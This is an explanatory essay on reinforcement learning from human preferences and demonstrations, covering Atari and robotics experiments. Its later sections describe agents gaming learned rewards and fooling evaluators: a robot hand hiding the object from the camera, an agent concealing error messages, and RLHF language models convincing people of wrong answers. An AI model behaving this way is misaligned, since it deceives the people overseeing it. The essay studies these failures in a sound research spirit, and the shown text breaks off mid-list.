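Christiano and colleagues supplied all the labels for these behaviours themselves, yet their instructions to contractors include an entry for driving level with other cars in Enduro. Under that entry, the car should neither overtake nor be overtaken, and it was fine to have no other cars around. An agent could have satisfied that last part by finding an empty stretch of road, but the videos and the team's description suggest that it learned to drive beside other cars.

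The Enduro result is probably the most informative of the three because the game's score rewards overtaking. An agent that had somehow learned the game's own reward would have passed the other cars, so staying level with them can only have come from the labels. Training took 4 million frames of play, much less than the 50 million steps of a standard Atari run. According to the notes accompanying his published code, Rahtz later trained an agent to do the same from human preferences, so someone outside the original team has reproduced at least one of the new behaviours. He also trained an agent to play Pong using the oracle's labels.

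Without a score, the team could report only what it saw. It gave no success rates for the backflips and no measurements from independent judges, and it didn't say how many attempts preceded the published videos. The evaluator who trained each agent belonged to the group that decided whether it had succeeded. Any viewer can confirm from the videos that the method can produce a recognisable backflip, but the evidence doesn't show how reliably it does so.

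Of the new behaviours, only the backflip can be compared with the result of a hand-written reward function. Christiano and colleagues write that it is unclear how to design such a function for these behaviours, but OpenAI's team wrote one in two hours that produced a backflip. The team considered that backflip less elegant than the one learned from human feedback.

This is probably because the formula rewards backward rotation but has no term for landing upright or stopping between flips, so a robot that tumbles continuously can earn a high reward. A person comparing clips can prefer the cleaner landing without defining what makes it clean. The programmer could have added a landing term after seeing the first results, but would have had to notice the problem, express it in terms of the robot's measurements and train again.

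The written formula has advantages too, since anyone can read it, check what it rewards and reuse it without collecting labels. The two-hour figure comes from one team's single attempt at one behaviour, and a better formula might have taken another hour or another week. The result supports only the claim that, for a movement that is easy to recognise but hard to describe, an hour of comparisons can do at least as well as a couple of hours of programming.

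### What an oracle can show about people

Much of the evidence about the method comes from an oracle, a program that answers perfectly, because the team could run many more experiments with it than with people. Kaufmann and colleagues think such synthetic feedback should be a core part of testing. It is cheap and consistent, and it lets researchers compare methods fairly on the number of labels they need and how well the final agent performs.

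But people get tired or distracted, misunderstand the task, and answer at uneven speeds. Some labellers give the same answer repeatedly to finish sooner. Labellers new to a game also become better judges of it with practice, so their standard can change during a run. Kaufmann and colleagues cite the contractor who disrupted the 2017 Hopper run as an example of the problems delays cause. They found no study measuring the effects of fatigue or distraction on this kind of training.

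In the Atari games, oracle runs could overestimate or underestimate how well the method works with human labels. From the oracle runs alone, one would expect it to work in Qbert and fail in Enduro, but with human labels the opposite happened. In Qbert, people couldn't judge what the oracle could compute. In Enduro, they understood what the agent was trying to do, which the oracle could not take into account. Oracle runs also give no information about agents that fool their evaluators, because an oracle can't be misled by how a clip looks.

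In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple compared synthetic labels with labels from a crowd of people on three simulated tasks, standing, walking and running. They found that synthetic labels were a good substitute for human ones in some circumstances. Agents trained on human labels did better early in training, while those trained on synthetic labels did better at the end, so which labels look better depends on when the experiment stops.

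Metcalf and colleagues found that human and synthetic labels didn't need to agree closely for the agents to perform similarly. Training only on the comparisons where people agreed with each other didn't meaningfully improve performance either. Researchers therefore can't judge how well an oracle replaces people from their rate of agreement alone. Metcalf's group concludes that synthetic labels are a reasonable tool for developing methods and for testing the effect of removing a component. This supports the 2017 team's use of its oracle, at least for choices such as the ensemble that don't depend on how people watch video.

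Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, write that most research on learning from human preferences in robotics uses an oracle because human labels cost too much. The exceptions are mostly demonstrations without a score, such as teaching a robot to lift its left leg. Zhu and colleagues cite four papers as examples and don't give a count, but Metcalf and colleagues make the same observation. The usual practice is therefore still much like the 2017 experiments, with oracles for the measurements and people for a few striking videos.

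Zhu and colleagues add that the oracles' perfect consistency can make it harder to learn what people prefer, partly because answers that never vary don't show how strong a preference is. In the group's simulations, a person supervised an agent and could take over the controls. The supervisor sometimes saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the agent would recover, and in some of those cases took over too late to prevent a crash.

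## Adding human demonstrations

Comparing two clips is informative only if one is better than the other. In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer searches an underground maze and earns the first points by reaching a key after a long series of climbs and jumps. An agent pressing buttons at random almost never reaches the key, so nearly every pair of its clips shows the explorer wandering without scoring, and the synthetic oracle labels the pair a tie.

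A reward model trained on ties learns to give every clip the same total. The software then rescales the model's output to its usual spread, which magnifies any small, meaningless differences, so the agent probably pursues noise. Its next clips are no more informative than the last. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or in Private Eye, a detective game where points are just as rare. In Hero, where a rescuer flies through a mine, the agents learned something, but extra labels did not help.

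A person could break these ties by preferring the clip that heads towards the key, but the contractors tried to guide exploration this way and it did not work. Comparisons also provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour, by the team's estimate. A recording of a person playing contains thousands of decisions and shows the parts of the game that a beginner never reaches.

One aim of the 2017 project was that the evaluator would only need to recognise good behaviour. Adding demonstrations gives up that aim, because someone has to be able to play the game.

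### From recorded play to comparisons

The recordings came from an expert game tester, who played between three and nine episodes of each game. They range from 10,475 agent steps in Breakout to 75,472 in Qbert, or about 12 to 84 minutes of play. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, had already used them to train agents that also received the game's real reward. Their algorithm, DQfD, is a version of DQN that learns from recorded play as well as its own. Ibarz and colleagues kept the algorithm and replaced the real reward with a reward model. Training went as follows:

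1. The agent learns to imitate the tester from 20,000 batches of recorded steps. The reward model is still untrained and outputs small random values, which add a little noise to the learning.
2. The imitating agent plays the game. The software picks 500 random pairs of clips from this play, and the evaluator labels them.
3. In some runs, the software also creates autolabels, which are comparisons that need no evaluator. It pairs each of the 1,000 agent clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as better.
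4. The reward model trains on 50,000 batches of these comparisons.
5. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches, this time with rewards from the trained reward model.
6. The main loop runs 500 times. In each round the agent plays and learns for 100,000 steps, the evaluator labels new random pairs, and the reward model trains for 6,250 batches.

The agent trains on the recordings twice because the policy and the reward model depend on each other. Training the reward model requires clips from a policy that already does something worth judging, and the Q-learning part of the policy's training requires rewards from the reward model for the recorded steps.

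The 500 initial labels are therefore based on clips of much better play than the 500 in the 2017 Atari experiments, where the evaluator compared clips of random behaviour.

Autolabels rely on the tester always playing better than the agent. After step 1 this is usually true, but the tester's clip in a given pair may show an uneventful moment. Autolabels are most useful where the oracle would have called most pairs a tie. A clip from deep inside the maze now beats a clip from the first room, even if nobody scores in either, so the reward model gets some evidence about places the agent has not reached. The team compares this to generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a network learns to tell human behaviour from the agent's and the agent earns reward when the network mistakes its behaviour for a human's. Here, the reward model also learns from the evaluator's judgements, so it can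 come to give higher reward to play that the tester never showed.

The team also tried asking for labels on pairs of demonstration clips to cover more of the game, but this made no difference to performance.

### Rating the demonstrator's actions highest

Recorded play causes a problem for Q-learning. In each situation, DQN estimates the value of all 18 joystick actions, but the recording shows the result of only the one the tester chose, so nothing corrects the other 17 estimates. DQN updates an action's value using the highest estimate for the next situation. If one of the 17 is far too high, training copies the error into the value of the action before it, and then the one before that.

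DQfD prevents this with an imitation loss, which applies only to recorded steps:

loss = max over a of [Q(o, a) + m(a)] − Q(o, a*)

Here a* is the tester's action, and m(a) is 0 for that action and a fixed margin for every other action. Hester and colleagues set the margin to 0.8, and Ibarz and colleagues set it to 1.

Suppose the tester moved left, and the agent's value estimates are 0.6 for moving left, 0.7 for jumping and 0.2 for standing still. With a margin of 1, the bracketed terms are 0.6, 1.7 and 1.2. The loss is 1.7 − 0.6 = 1.1, and training lowers the value of jumping and raises the value of moving left. The loss reaches zero when the value of moving left exceeds that of every other action by at least 1.

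The margin of 1 is large compared with the reward model's output, which has a standard deviation of 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, the margin is worth about 22 consecutive steps of reward one standard deviation above average. In situations the recordings cover, the agent will abandon the tester's choice only if the learned reward heavily and consistently favours a different action. The loss has no direct effect in other situations, but it still affects similar ones because the same network estimates all the values.

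The demonstrations also stay in the replay buffer permanently, while the agent's own steps are eventually replaced by newer ones. A bonus makes the learner replay the demonstrations more often.

Hester and colleagues tested how much the imitation loss matters when the agent receives the real reward. Without the imitation loss, the agent started out much worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Qbert and improved more slowly. Two earlier methods that put demonstrations into the replay buffer without an imitation loss did much worse than DQfD in both games.

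Imitation alone is not enough either. An agent that only imitated the tester scored below the tester in all 42 of the group's games. Small mistakes take an imitator into situations the tester never met, and the recordings don't show how to recover.

### Where demonstrations helped

Ibarz and colleagues compared four set-ups on their nine games: imitation alone, comparisons alone, both together, and both with autolabels. They ran each set-up that used comparisons with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, and repeated each experiment three times. The synthetic oracle provided most of the labels.

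Demonstrations made a large difference in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat an agent with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Scores improved significantly with only 20 per cent of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, and were about as good with 50 per cent as with all of them.

The team also put scores from all nine games on a common scale, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the best result from any set-up. With demonstrations, autolabels and 3,400 labels, the agent's score on its worst game was higher than its median score across the games with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Adding demonstrations typically cut the human time needed for the same performance by about half.

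In the other five games, demonstrations mostly made little difference, but they were harmful in Enduro and possibly in Seaquest. The tester was a fairly poor Enduro driver, so the imitation loss kept pulling the agent back towards driving it could easily have improved on. Extra labels raised the Enduro score only without demonstrations.

Autolabels had similarly mixed effects. They improved results in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, made little difference in most other games, and lowered the score in Breakout. The best way to play Breakout is to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, and the tester never did this. An autolabel can therefore teach the reward model to prefer the tester's ordinary play to a clip of the agent starting a higher-scoring strategy.

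With demonstrations and comparisons together, the agent beat the imitation baseline in eight of nine games, all except Private Eye. It won under every condition, including the smallest number of labels, in only six. A third figure, seven, appears in the abstract and again in the discussion, where it refers to about 1,000 comparisons. Six is the safest number because it doesn't depend on choosing the right amount of feedback.

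In Private Eye, imitation is hard to beat even for an agent with the real reward, and adding comparisons without autolabels made performance much worse. Most pairs there are ties, so the learned reward probably contained little information, and training on it gradually undid what the agent had learned from the tester's demonstrations.

### Compared with the real reward and the tester

The scores below are from Ibarz and colleagues. The first two score columns are for agents trained with 6,800 labels, and the agents in the second also had demonstrations and autolabels. The third is for DQfD trained with the real reward.

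| Game | Comparisons alone | Comparisons and demonstrations | Real reward and demonstrations | Tester's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 100 | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | No gain from extra labels | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 11 | −8 |
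| Private Eye | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

Agents trained on the learned reward scored higher than those trained on the real one in Pong and Private Eye and lower in the other seven games. They reached about two thirds of the real-reward score in Montezuma's Revenge, a third in Hero and only 4 per cent in Seaquest.

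The team points out that the comparison with DQfD is unequal. Each label compares two clips of 25 steps, so 6,800 labels give feedback on at most 340,000 steps, less than 1 per cent of the 50 million in a run. They argue that a fair test would give DQfD the real reward on only 1 per cent of its steps, and that it would then do very poorly, but they report no results for this. The table still shows how much performance a designer gives up by having comparisons instead of a score.

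Some of the gap comes from differences in reward size, which comparisons convey only indirectly. Hester and colleagues transformed each reward r to sign(r) · log(1 + |r|), so a reward of 25,000 in Private Eye counted about four times as much as a reward of 10, whereas clipping would have made them equal.

In Seaquest the cause is at least partly the small penalty for running out of air. The tester must have surfaced for air many times to average more than 74,000 points, so the recordings include surfacing. The agents still never learned to do it, because demonstrations can't make up for a learned reward that favours staying underwater.

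Ibarz and colleagues describe their agents as superhuman in Pong and Enduro, but the comparison is with one person's recordings, and the label reflects that tester's skill more than the agents'. In Pong, the tester lost by 8 points on average and never did better than a draw. In Enduro, the tester's best episode scored 803, and the agents beat the tester in every condition. The Breakout score of 85 is also slightly above the tester's best episode, 79, but results in that game varied a lot between runs, which may be why the team didn't count it. According to Hester and colleagues, the same tester was much worse than an ordinary DQN agent in many games, including Breakout and Pong, and much better in others, including Private Eye.

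### Removing the imitation loss

The Enduro result suggests using demonstrations only to get the agent started. Ibarz and colleagues tried this by gradually phasing out the imitation loss, which raised the Enduro score but lowered scores in the games that depend most on demonstrations, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

A policy trained on a learned reward may need an anchor to human behaviour, like the KL penalty used for language models, to stop it from drifting towards the reward model's errors. Consistent with this, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye were among the three games in which agents exploited a frozen reward model.

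However, agents with the real reward depend on demonstrations in these games too. Hester and colleagues let their algorithm choose how often to replay each recorded step, based on how wrong its value estimate for that step was. In most games, the share of replayed steps that came from recordings levelled off. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, another game with very rare points, it kept growing, which the group attributes to the agent reaching new screens where the recordings became useful again. A method that put demonstrations in the replay buffer only at the start and later overwrote them did much worse in Montezuma's Revenge. These agents had no reward model to exploit, so they must have needed the recordings to find the next points.

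Phasing out the loss therefore removed both guidance and protection, and the experiment can't show which change caused the drop. Repeating it with the real reward would have helped separate the two. If the score fell just as far, exploration would be the main cause. Any further fall with the learned reward would measure the effect of that reward's errors.

The imitation loss also protects less than a KL penalty, which applies to everything the new policy produces. The imitation loss applies only in situations recorded in the demonstrations, so it doesn't constrain the agent's behavior far from them.

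### Learning from ranked recordings

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argued in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that the imitation loss was the wrong way to use demonstrations. They said it makes the agent prefer the demonstrator's actions, so the agent often performs significantly worse than the demonstrator despite thousands of labels. Their method, T-REX, uses recorded demonstrations only to learn a reward.

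For each of eight Atari games, the demonstrations were 12 full recordings of different quality, ranked from worst to best. They came from snapshots of a reinforcement learning agent at different stages of training with the true score, not from people, and the ranking also came from that score. Ranking 12 recordings gives 66 comparisons. To get more training data, the software cut 6,000 pairs of shorter clips from the recordings and labelled the clip from the higher-ranked recording as better. The reward model used the same design and Bradley–Terry formula as that of Ibarz and colleagues. A policy then trained from scratch on the finished reward model for 50 million frames, a quarter of the experience in the 2018 runs, with no further labels.

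T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of the eight games and scored 0 in the other, Hero. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 587 in Enduro, where the best scored 84.

These are gains over weak players. The best Seaquest demonstration scored 600, so T-REX beat the demonstrator with 747, but the tester in the other experiments averaged 74,374. In Qbert, T-REX scored 32,346, more than double the 14,000 reported by Ibarz and colleagues, but Brown and colleagues found that the agent had learned to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the pyramid. This trick appeared in none of the demonstrations, and the learned reward tracked the game's score poorly, so the high score was partly luck. In Pong, the reward model learned to reward long games without a clear winner, similar to what happened with the 2017 agent that received all its labels at the start.

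The group also tried rankings from people. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared pairs of recordings, and the most common of six judgements became the label for each pair. If they judged all 66 pairs, that is 396 judgements per game. The labels agreed with the true scores in 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. With recordings of novice human players, it beat the best human in three of five games but not in Montezuma's Revenge.

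T-REX shows that a few ranked recordings can replace thousands of online labels when the recordings already show gradual progress. It doesn't solve the exploration problem, because the policy still starts out random and has to find the rewarded situations by itself. T-REX failed on Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent that first imitates the tester has a large advantage.

### Starting from a policy that can already do the task

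Later work mostly trains the policy to imitate humans before collecting any comparisons. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) followed each step of the procedure for training chatbots in *Bleeding Edge*, a commercial 3D team game. The player had about ten seconds to cross an island and reach one of three launch pads. A random agent never reached one. A network of 103 million parameters, trained to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, reached one 56 per cent of the time, and further training to imitate 300 selected trajectories raised this to 89 per cent.

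The agent trained by imitation used all three pads, as people do. To make it use only one, the team had a program compare whole trajectories. The program ranked those that reached the chosen pad higher and, among those, the quicker ones. The reward model reused the part of the agent's network that processes the screen, and after training on about 100 comparisons it correctly predicted more than 90 per cent of held-out ones. Reinforcement learning on this reward then made the agent go to the chosen pad consistently.

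A reward model with its own randomly initialized image encoder did worse at every number of comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues found the opposite on Atari, where copying weights from the policy to the reward model made training unstable. This is probably because the 2024 network had already learned visual features from thousands of hours of play, while the Atari policy had only a short recording to learn from. The 2024 task was also much easier to judge than an Atari game, since judging a comparison mostly meant checking which pad the player had reached.

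Robotics researchers have also trained on demonstrations first and preferences second. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) started with PI0.5, a general-purpose robot policy that takes camera images and written instructions. It never put a cube on a plate with their robot arm, so they first trained it further on 100 demonstrations. They then set a preference for lifting the cube much higher on the way to the plate, which the demonstrations did not show. In each of three rounds, the robot made 50 attempts and the software selected those that best met the preference. With these 150 labelled attempts, the maximum height rose from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres.

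PrefPI has no reward model. In each round, the policy trains in two modes, one on the preferred attempts and the other on all successful attempts so far. The method then steers the policy by exaggerating the difference between the two modes, with the successful attempts as the anchor. On the real robot, the success rate mostly stayed above 90 per cent, but in simulation more aggressive steering reduced it by 20 to 30 per cent. A policy can therefore move well beyond its starting behaviour in small steps, with some loss of reliability.

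A policy can learn from flawed demonstrations if people can say what is wrong with them. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) starts from recordings of mixed quality. Annotators name their own criteria, such as speed, hygiene or careful placement, and compare two attempts on each. For moving toast from a tray to a plate, they compared 295 pairs and made more than 1,477 judgements, about five per pair. The policy learns to imitate every recording together with its scores on these criteria, so at run time an operator can request behaviour that would score highly on all of them.

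Across four tasks on real robots, this method beat the next best by 38 percentage points on average, with 20 trials per method on each task. The comparison included a version that asked only which attempt was better overall, as the 2017 paper did. That question is hard to answer when the robot picks up the toast with its gripper in one attempt, and uses the spatula but drops the toast in the other. In a simulated task, the recordings showed only fast placement on the left peg and slow placement on the right, but the policy learned to place quickly on the right.

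### Carrying over a reward, or correcting the robot as it works

Human judgements from one task can also help with the next. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 human comparisons on each of the earlier tasks (usually two or three) and none on the new one. They transferred the reward model and the network that summarises behaviour, but the policy still had to learn the new task. During training, the software matched pairs of clips from the new task to similar pairs from the earlier ones and reused the human judgements of those pairs, giving less weight to doubtful matches.

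In simulation, the group reports results as good as or better than a method that received labels from the true reward on the new task. The earlier tasks were closely related to the new ones, such as closing a drawer before opening a door, and performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points when the robot's body changed as well. The earlier tasks provide a prior about what people like, which would not help an agent that can't find any behavior people would like.

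*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts closer to the 2017 setup. Its real robot arm begins with nearly random actions and a small set of successful demonstrations, and a person takes over the controls when it goes wrong. Each takeover counts as a comparison in which the person's action beats the one the policy proposed. The group collects no clip comparisons.

A learned weight between 0 and 1 sets how strongly each correction pulls on the policy. The weight falls in situations where the robot's own action looks as good as the person's. This is more selective than the approach Ibarz and colleagues tried in 2018, which phased out the imitation loss everywhere at once, because the weight can fall where the robot has caught up and stay high elsewhere. The method depends on trustworthy value estimates, which it gets from a separate signal that indicates whether the task succeeded. The 2018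 agents had only a learned reward.

| | What training starts from | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | Imitation of 3 to 9 recorded episodes | 1,133 to 6,800 pairs of clips, plus up to 1,000 autolabels |
| Brown and colleagues | Random policy, with a reward learned from 12 ranked recordings | 66 implied by the ranking |
| Jelley and colleagues | Imitation of 9,875 hours of play, then 300 selected trajectories | About 100 for a reward model over 90 per cent accurate |
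| Rho and colleagues | General robot policy, then 100 demonstrations | 150 attempts, sorted by preference |
| Torne and colleagues | Recordings of mixed quality | 295 pairs with over 1,477 judgements, on one task |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward model from earlier tasks | 100 per earlier task, none on the new one |
| Mo and colleagues | Nearly random policy and a few demonstrations | None; each takeover counts as a preference |

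The counts in the last column aren't directly comparable, because a judgement in the 2018 work covers less than two seconds of play, while one in the later robot work can cover a whole attempt at a task. The smaller counts are also for adjustments to a skill the policy already has, such as choosing among three launch pads or lifting a cube higher, whereas the Atari labels had to help teach the game.

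## When the evaluator errs or is fooled

Demonstrations help an agent reach the difficult parts of a game, but the evaluator's answers still shape what it learns to do there. Ibarz and colleagues repeated their demonstration runs with labels from contractors who had no experience of reinforcement learning, in place of labels from a synthetic oracle. Agents trained on the contractors' labels did better only in BeamRider. The two groups did about equally well in most games, but the agents trained on human labels were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

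A human label can mislead the agent for three reasons. The evaluator may mislabel a clip by accident, may judge carefully but want something different from what the score measures, or may be fooled by a clip that looks right although the agent has not done the task. Extra labels reduce the effect of accidental errors, but they do little about a mismatched goal and make fooling worse.

### Slips

The contractors made mistakes 5 to 10 per cent of the time, which mattered little in most games. But in Montezuma's Revenge, performance fell significantly when Ibarz and colleagues added mistakes at that rate to the oracle's labels, which partly explains why human labels worked so badly there.

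Random mistakes usually do little harm because they don't favour any particular behaviour. If an evaluator gets one comparison in ten wrong, they still prefer good play to bad play nine times out of ten, so the reward model ranks good play higher.

Montezuma's Revenge is probably different because most of its comparisons are ties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 200 of 6,800 comparisons include a clip that scores points. If evaluators err on 5 per cent of these, they spoil about 10, which is harmless. But if they err at the same rate on the 6,600 ties, they create about 330 false preferences between clips that score nothing, more than the 190 correct ones. The false preferences point in different directions and partly cancel out, but the reward model has very little real evidence to learn from.

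People also miss small differences that a program can compute. In Qbert, the reward model trained on human labels did not distinguish between colouring one tile and colouring two in a short stretch of play, but the model trained on oracle labels did. Across 1,000 steps, both models matched the score well. Hero showed a similar pattern.

### A different idea of good play

In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. An agent trained on their answers could therefore gain by letting a difficult ball go, because the game restarts with an easy one to hit.

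Short clips may have encouraged this. A 1.7-second clip often shows the paddle returning the ball but no point being scored, so the return is the only good play the evaluator sees. The 2017 written rules listed hitting the ball as good play in Breakout, but for Pong they mentioned only winning and losing points. In Pong, extra human labels improved the score significantly, so the mismatch there was only partial.

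In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The explorer has to make dangerous jumps to reach the key, but it rarely dies if it stays still. The contractors may have been following instructions, since the 2017 instructions for Atari call a clip that shows a death "definitely bad" and the 2018 contractors received similar guidance.

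The contractors tried to guide exploration by preferring clips in which the explorer seemed to be heading somewhere. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating useless behaviour.

This probably happens because the Atari reward model takes only the last four frames as input. Those frames don't show whether the explorer has just arrived at a promising ledge or has been standing there for a minute, so the model gives the same reward on every step. Suppose that reward is 0.05, which is one standard deviation of the predicted reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying on the ledge forever is worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5. If reaching the key is rewarded only once, that reward has to be about 100 times the ledge's reward per step to make leaving worthwhile.

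Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem with a hand-written reward in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post about agents that satisfy the letter of an objective but not its purpose. A boat in a racing game earned extra reward for hitting green blocks, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. They note that such extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward gives each situation a value and rewards the agent for the change in that value, so the agent gains reward by moving towards the key and loses it by moving back. Standing still on the ledge, or running back and forth, then earns nothing overall.

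Comparisons of short clips produce rewards of this form only by luck. Human encouragement helped the Ant and the Enduro car, probably because the encouraged behaviour was worth repeating indefinitely. A car that keeps closing on the car ahead eventually passes it. Encouraging an explorer to head right would not work as well, because an explorer who keeps heading right ends up against a wall.

On a task without a score, the evaluator's wishes define the goal, but their choices between clips can still favor behavior they don't want. The person who preferred the clips without deaths answered reasonably each time, yet the agent that best fit those answers was an explorer who never moved. This is less of a concern when the evaluator compares whole attempts.

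### The hand in front of the camera

In the best-known example of evaluators being fooled in this research, a simulated robot meant to grasp items instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for evaluators to judge depth. The first-hand evidence is a short passage and an animation in the OpenAI post that announced the method on 13 June 2017.

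The post does not report how many times the team ran the experiment, how many labels it used, or how well the hand grasped objects after the fix. The paper by Christiano and colleagues does not mention the hand, and none of its eight robot tasks involves grasping. But Krakovna and colleagues credit the paper in their 2020 post, which describes the hand as hovering between the camera and the object. Jan Leike and Shane Legg worked on both the paper and the 2020 post, so the description is probably reliable even though the post credits the wrong document. The example shows that an agent trained with this method can fool its evaluators, but not how often this happens.

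Since there are no figures, these numbers are invented to show the mechanism. Suppose that an untrained hand, moving at random, blocks the view of the object in 20 per cent of clips, truly grasps it in 2 per cent and visibly fails in the other 78 per cent. If blocking and grasping look the same on screen, the evaluator will prefer both to a visible failure and rate them equally. About 91 per cent of the clips that look successful (20 out of 22) show a blocked view.

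A reward model that fits these answers perfectly must give blocking and grasping the same reward. If training on this reward makes both a hundred times more common relative to visible failure, the ratio of blocking to grasping to visible failure goes from 20:2:78 to 2,000:200:78. The hand then blocks the view in 88 per cent of clips and grasps the object in 9 per cent, so 97 per cent look successful to the evaluator.

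In practice the imbalance would probably be worse. To grasp the object, the fingers must close in the right place at the right time, while the hand can block the view from many positions. The policy can therefore learn to block the view reliably long before it can grasp reliably, and until then some of its grasp attempts will leave the object visibly on the table.

### Why more labels don't help

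Online labels correct reward hacking because the evaluator marks down behaviour that the reward model overrates. But when an agent fools its evaluator, the reward model correctly predicts that the evaluator will approve of the behaviour. In the example above, about 31 per cent of the first pairs compare a blocked view with a visible failure. The evaluator always prefers the blocked view in these pairs and never marks it down in the others. Later in training, when both clips usually look like successful grasps, the evaluator chooses by smaller details, such as how steady the hand looks. These answers would teach the hand to block the view more convincingly.

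Krakovna and colleagues make a similar distinction. They attribute the hand's behaviour to inaccurate human feedback and list poor generalisation by the reward model as a separate cause. They write that more feedback can correct an agent that exploits the reward model's inaccuracies, but this can work only if the feedback is accurate.

The synthetic oracle can't reveal the problem either, because it ranks a blocked view below a real grasp however similar they look. Adding random mistakes to its answers doesn't make the test realistic, because they affect all behaviours equally, whereas a fooled evaluator makes the same mistake about the same behaviour every time. To reproduce the hand's behaviour, a programmer would have to restrict the oracle to what the camera shows.

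### Judging from a limited view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study such an evaluator mathematically. In their model, the policy acts on the full state of the world, but the evaluator sees only part of it. From what is visible, the evaluator forms a belief about what happened, and prefers the clip with the higher expected return (total reward) under that belief. The learning algorithm wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything. It therefore learns

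G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

where s is what really happened, O(s) is what the evaluator saw of it, and B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability the evaluator then gives to each possible course of events s′. G is the true return, and the sum runs over every s′.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same, then even with unlimited comparisons, the best policy under the learned reward is the one with the highest average G_obs. Training therefore favours whatever looks best to the evaluator.

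In the hand example, suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and everything else 0, and q is the evaluator's estimate of the probability that a hand covering the object is holding it. G_obs is q for a grasp, q for a blocked view and 0 for a visible failure. A trusting evaluator might have a q of 0.9. An evaluator who knew the odds for random movement would have a q of 2/22, or about 0.09, but would still prefer the blocked view to a visible failure. Suspicion alone therefore doesn't prevent the problem. Lang and colleagues show that the error disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the current policy behaves and reasons perfectly, which they call unrealistic.

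Lang and colleagues also name two ways a policy can go wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better than a reference policy, and the evaluator overestimates it by more. In *overjustification*, the policy gives up some true return so that the evaluator underestimates it less. A hand that wasted time holding each object up to the camera would be an example. They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these faults relative to the truly best one.

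Suppose the hand's best attempts at grasping succeed 80 per cent of the time and otherwise end in a visible drop. Their average G_obs is 0.8q, while a hand that always blocks the view gets q. Blocking is deceptive inflation because it looks better but achieves nothing, and the evaluator overestimates it by q on every attempt.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on tiny simulated tasks, such as installing software while the evaluator reads only a log. When the simulated evaluator was too trusting, the agent learned to hide error messages, and it changed its behaviour at the level of suspicion the theory predicted. Unlike real people, the simulated evaluators weigh probabilities consistently, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but don't measure how often people are fooled.

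### Whether to call it deception

Under this method, an agent can mislead its evaluator without a plan to do so, although OpenAI's phrase "trick the evaluators" and Krakovna and colleagues' statement that the hand "learned to fool" its evaluator both suggest one. Clips with a blocked view won comparisons, so the learning algorithm made the movements that led to them more probable. This would happen even if the policy had no information about the camera or the person watching.

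Lang and colleagues use the word "deceptive" deliberately, basing it on a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Their own test compares only outcomes, so it applies to a simple robot as well as a chatbot and doesn't require looking inside the network. They also mention research that includes intention in the definition.

Moving the camera could have shown more about what the policy had learned. If the hand had stayed where it was, the policy had learned only a position that happened to work. If the hand had moved into the new line of sight, the policy must have been using information about the camera, though even this would not prove intent. OpenAI reports no such test. "Fooling" is therefore a fair description of the effect on the evaluator, but the hand's behavior isn't evidence that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

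### People and vision models as judges

The clearest measurement of people being fooled comes from language models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right, and compared their verdicts with the known correct answers. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on a question-answering test and by 18.3 per cent on a programming test. The researchers used an ordinary RLHF procedure and did not train the models to mislead; the effect came from optimising for approval.

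In robotics, researchers increasingly replace the human evaluator with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. These judges often make the same kind of error as the person who watched the hand:

- *Contact.* In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), vision models reported that a gripper had touched an object and tried to grasp it when it had touched nothing. Gemini 3.1 did this more than half the time.
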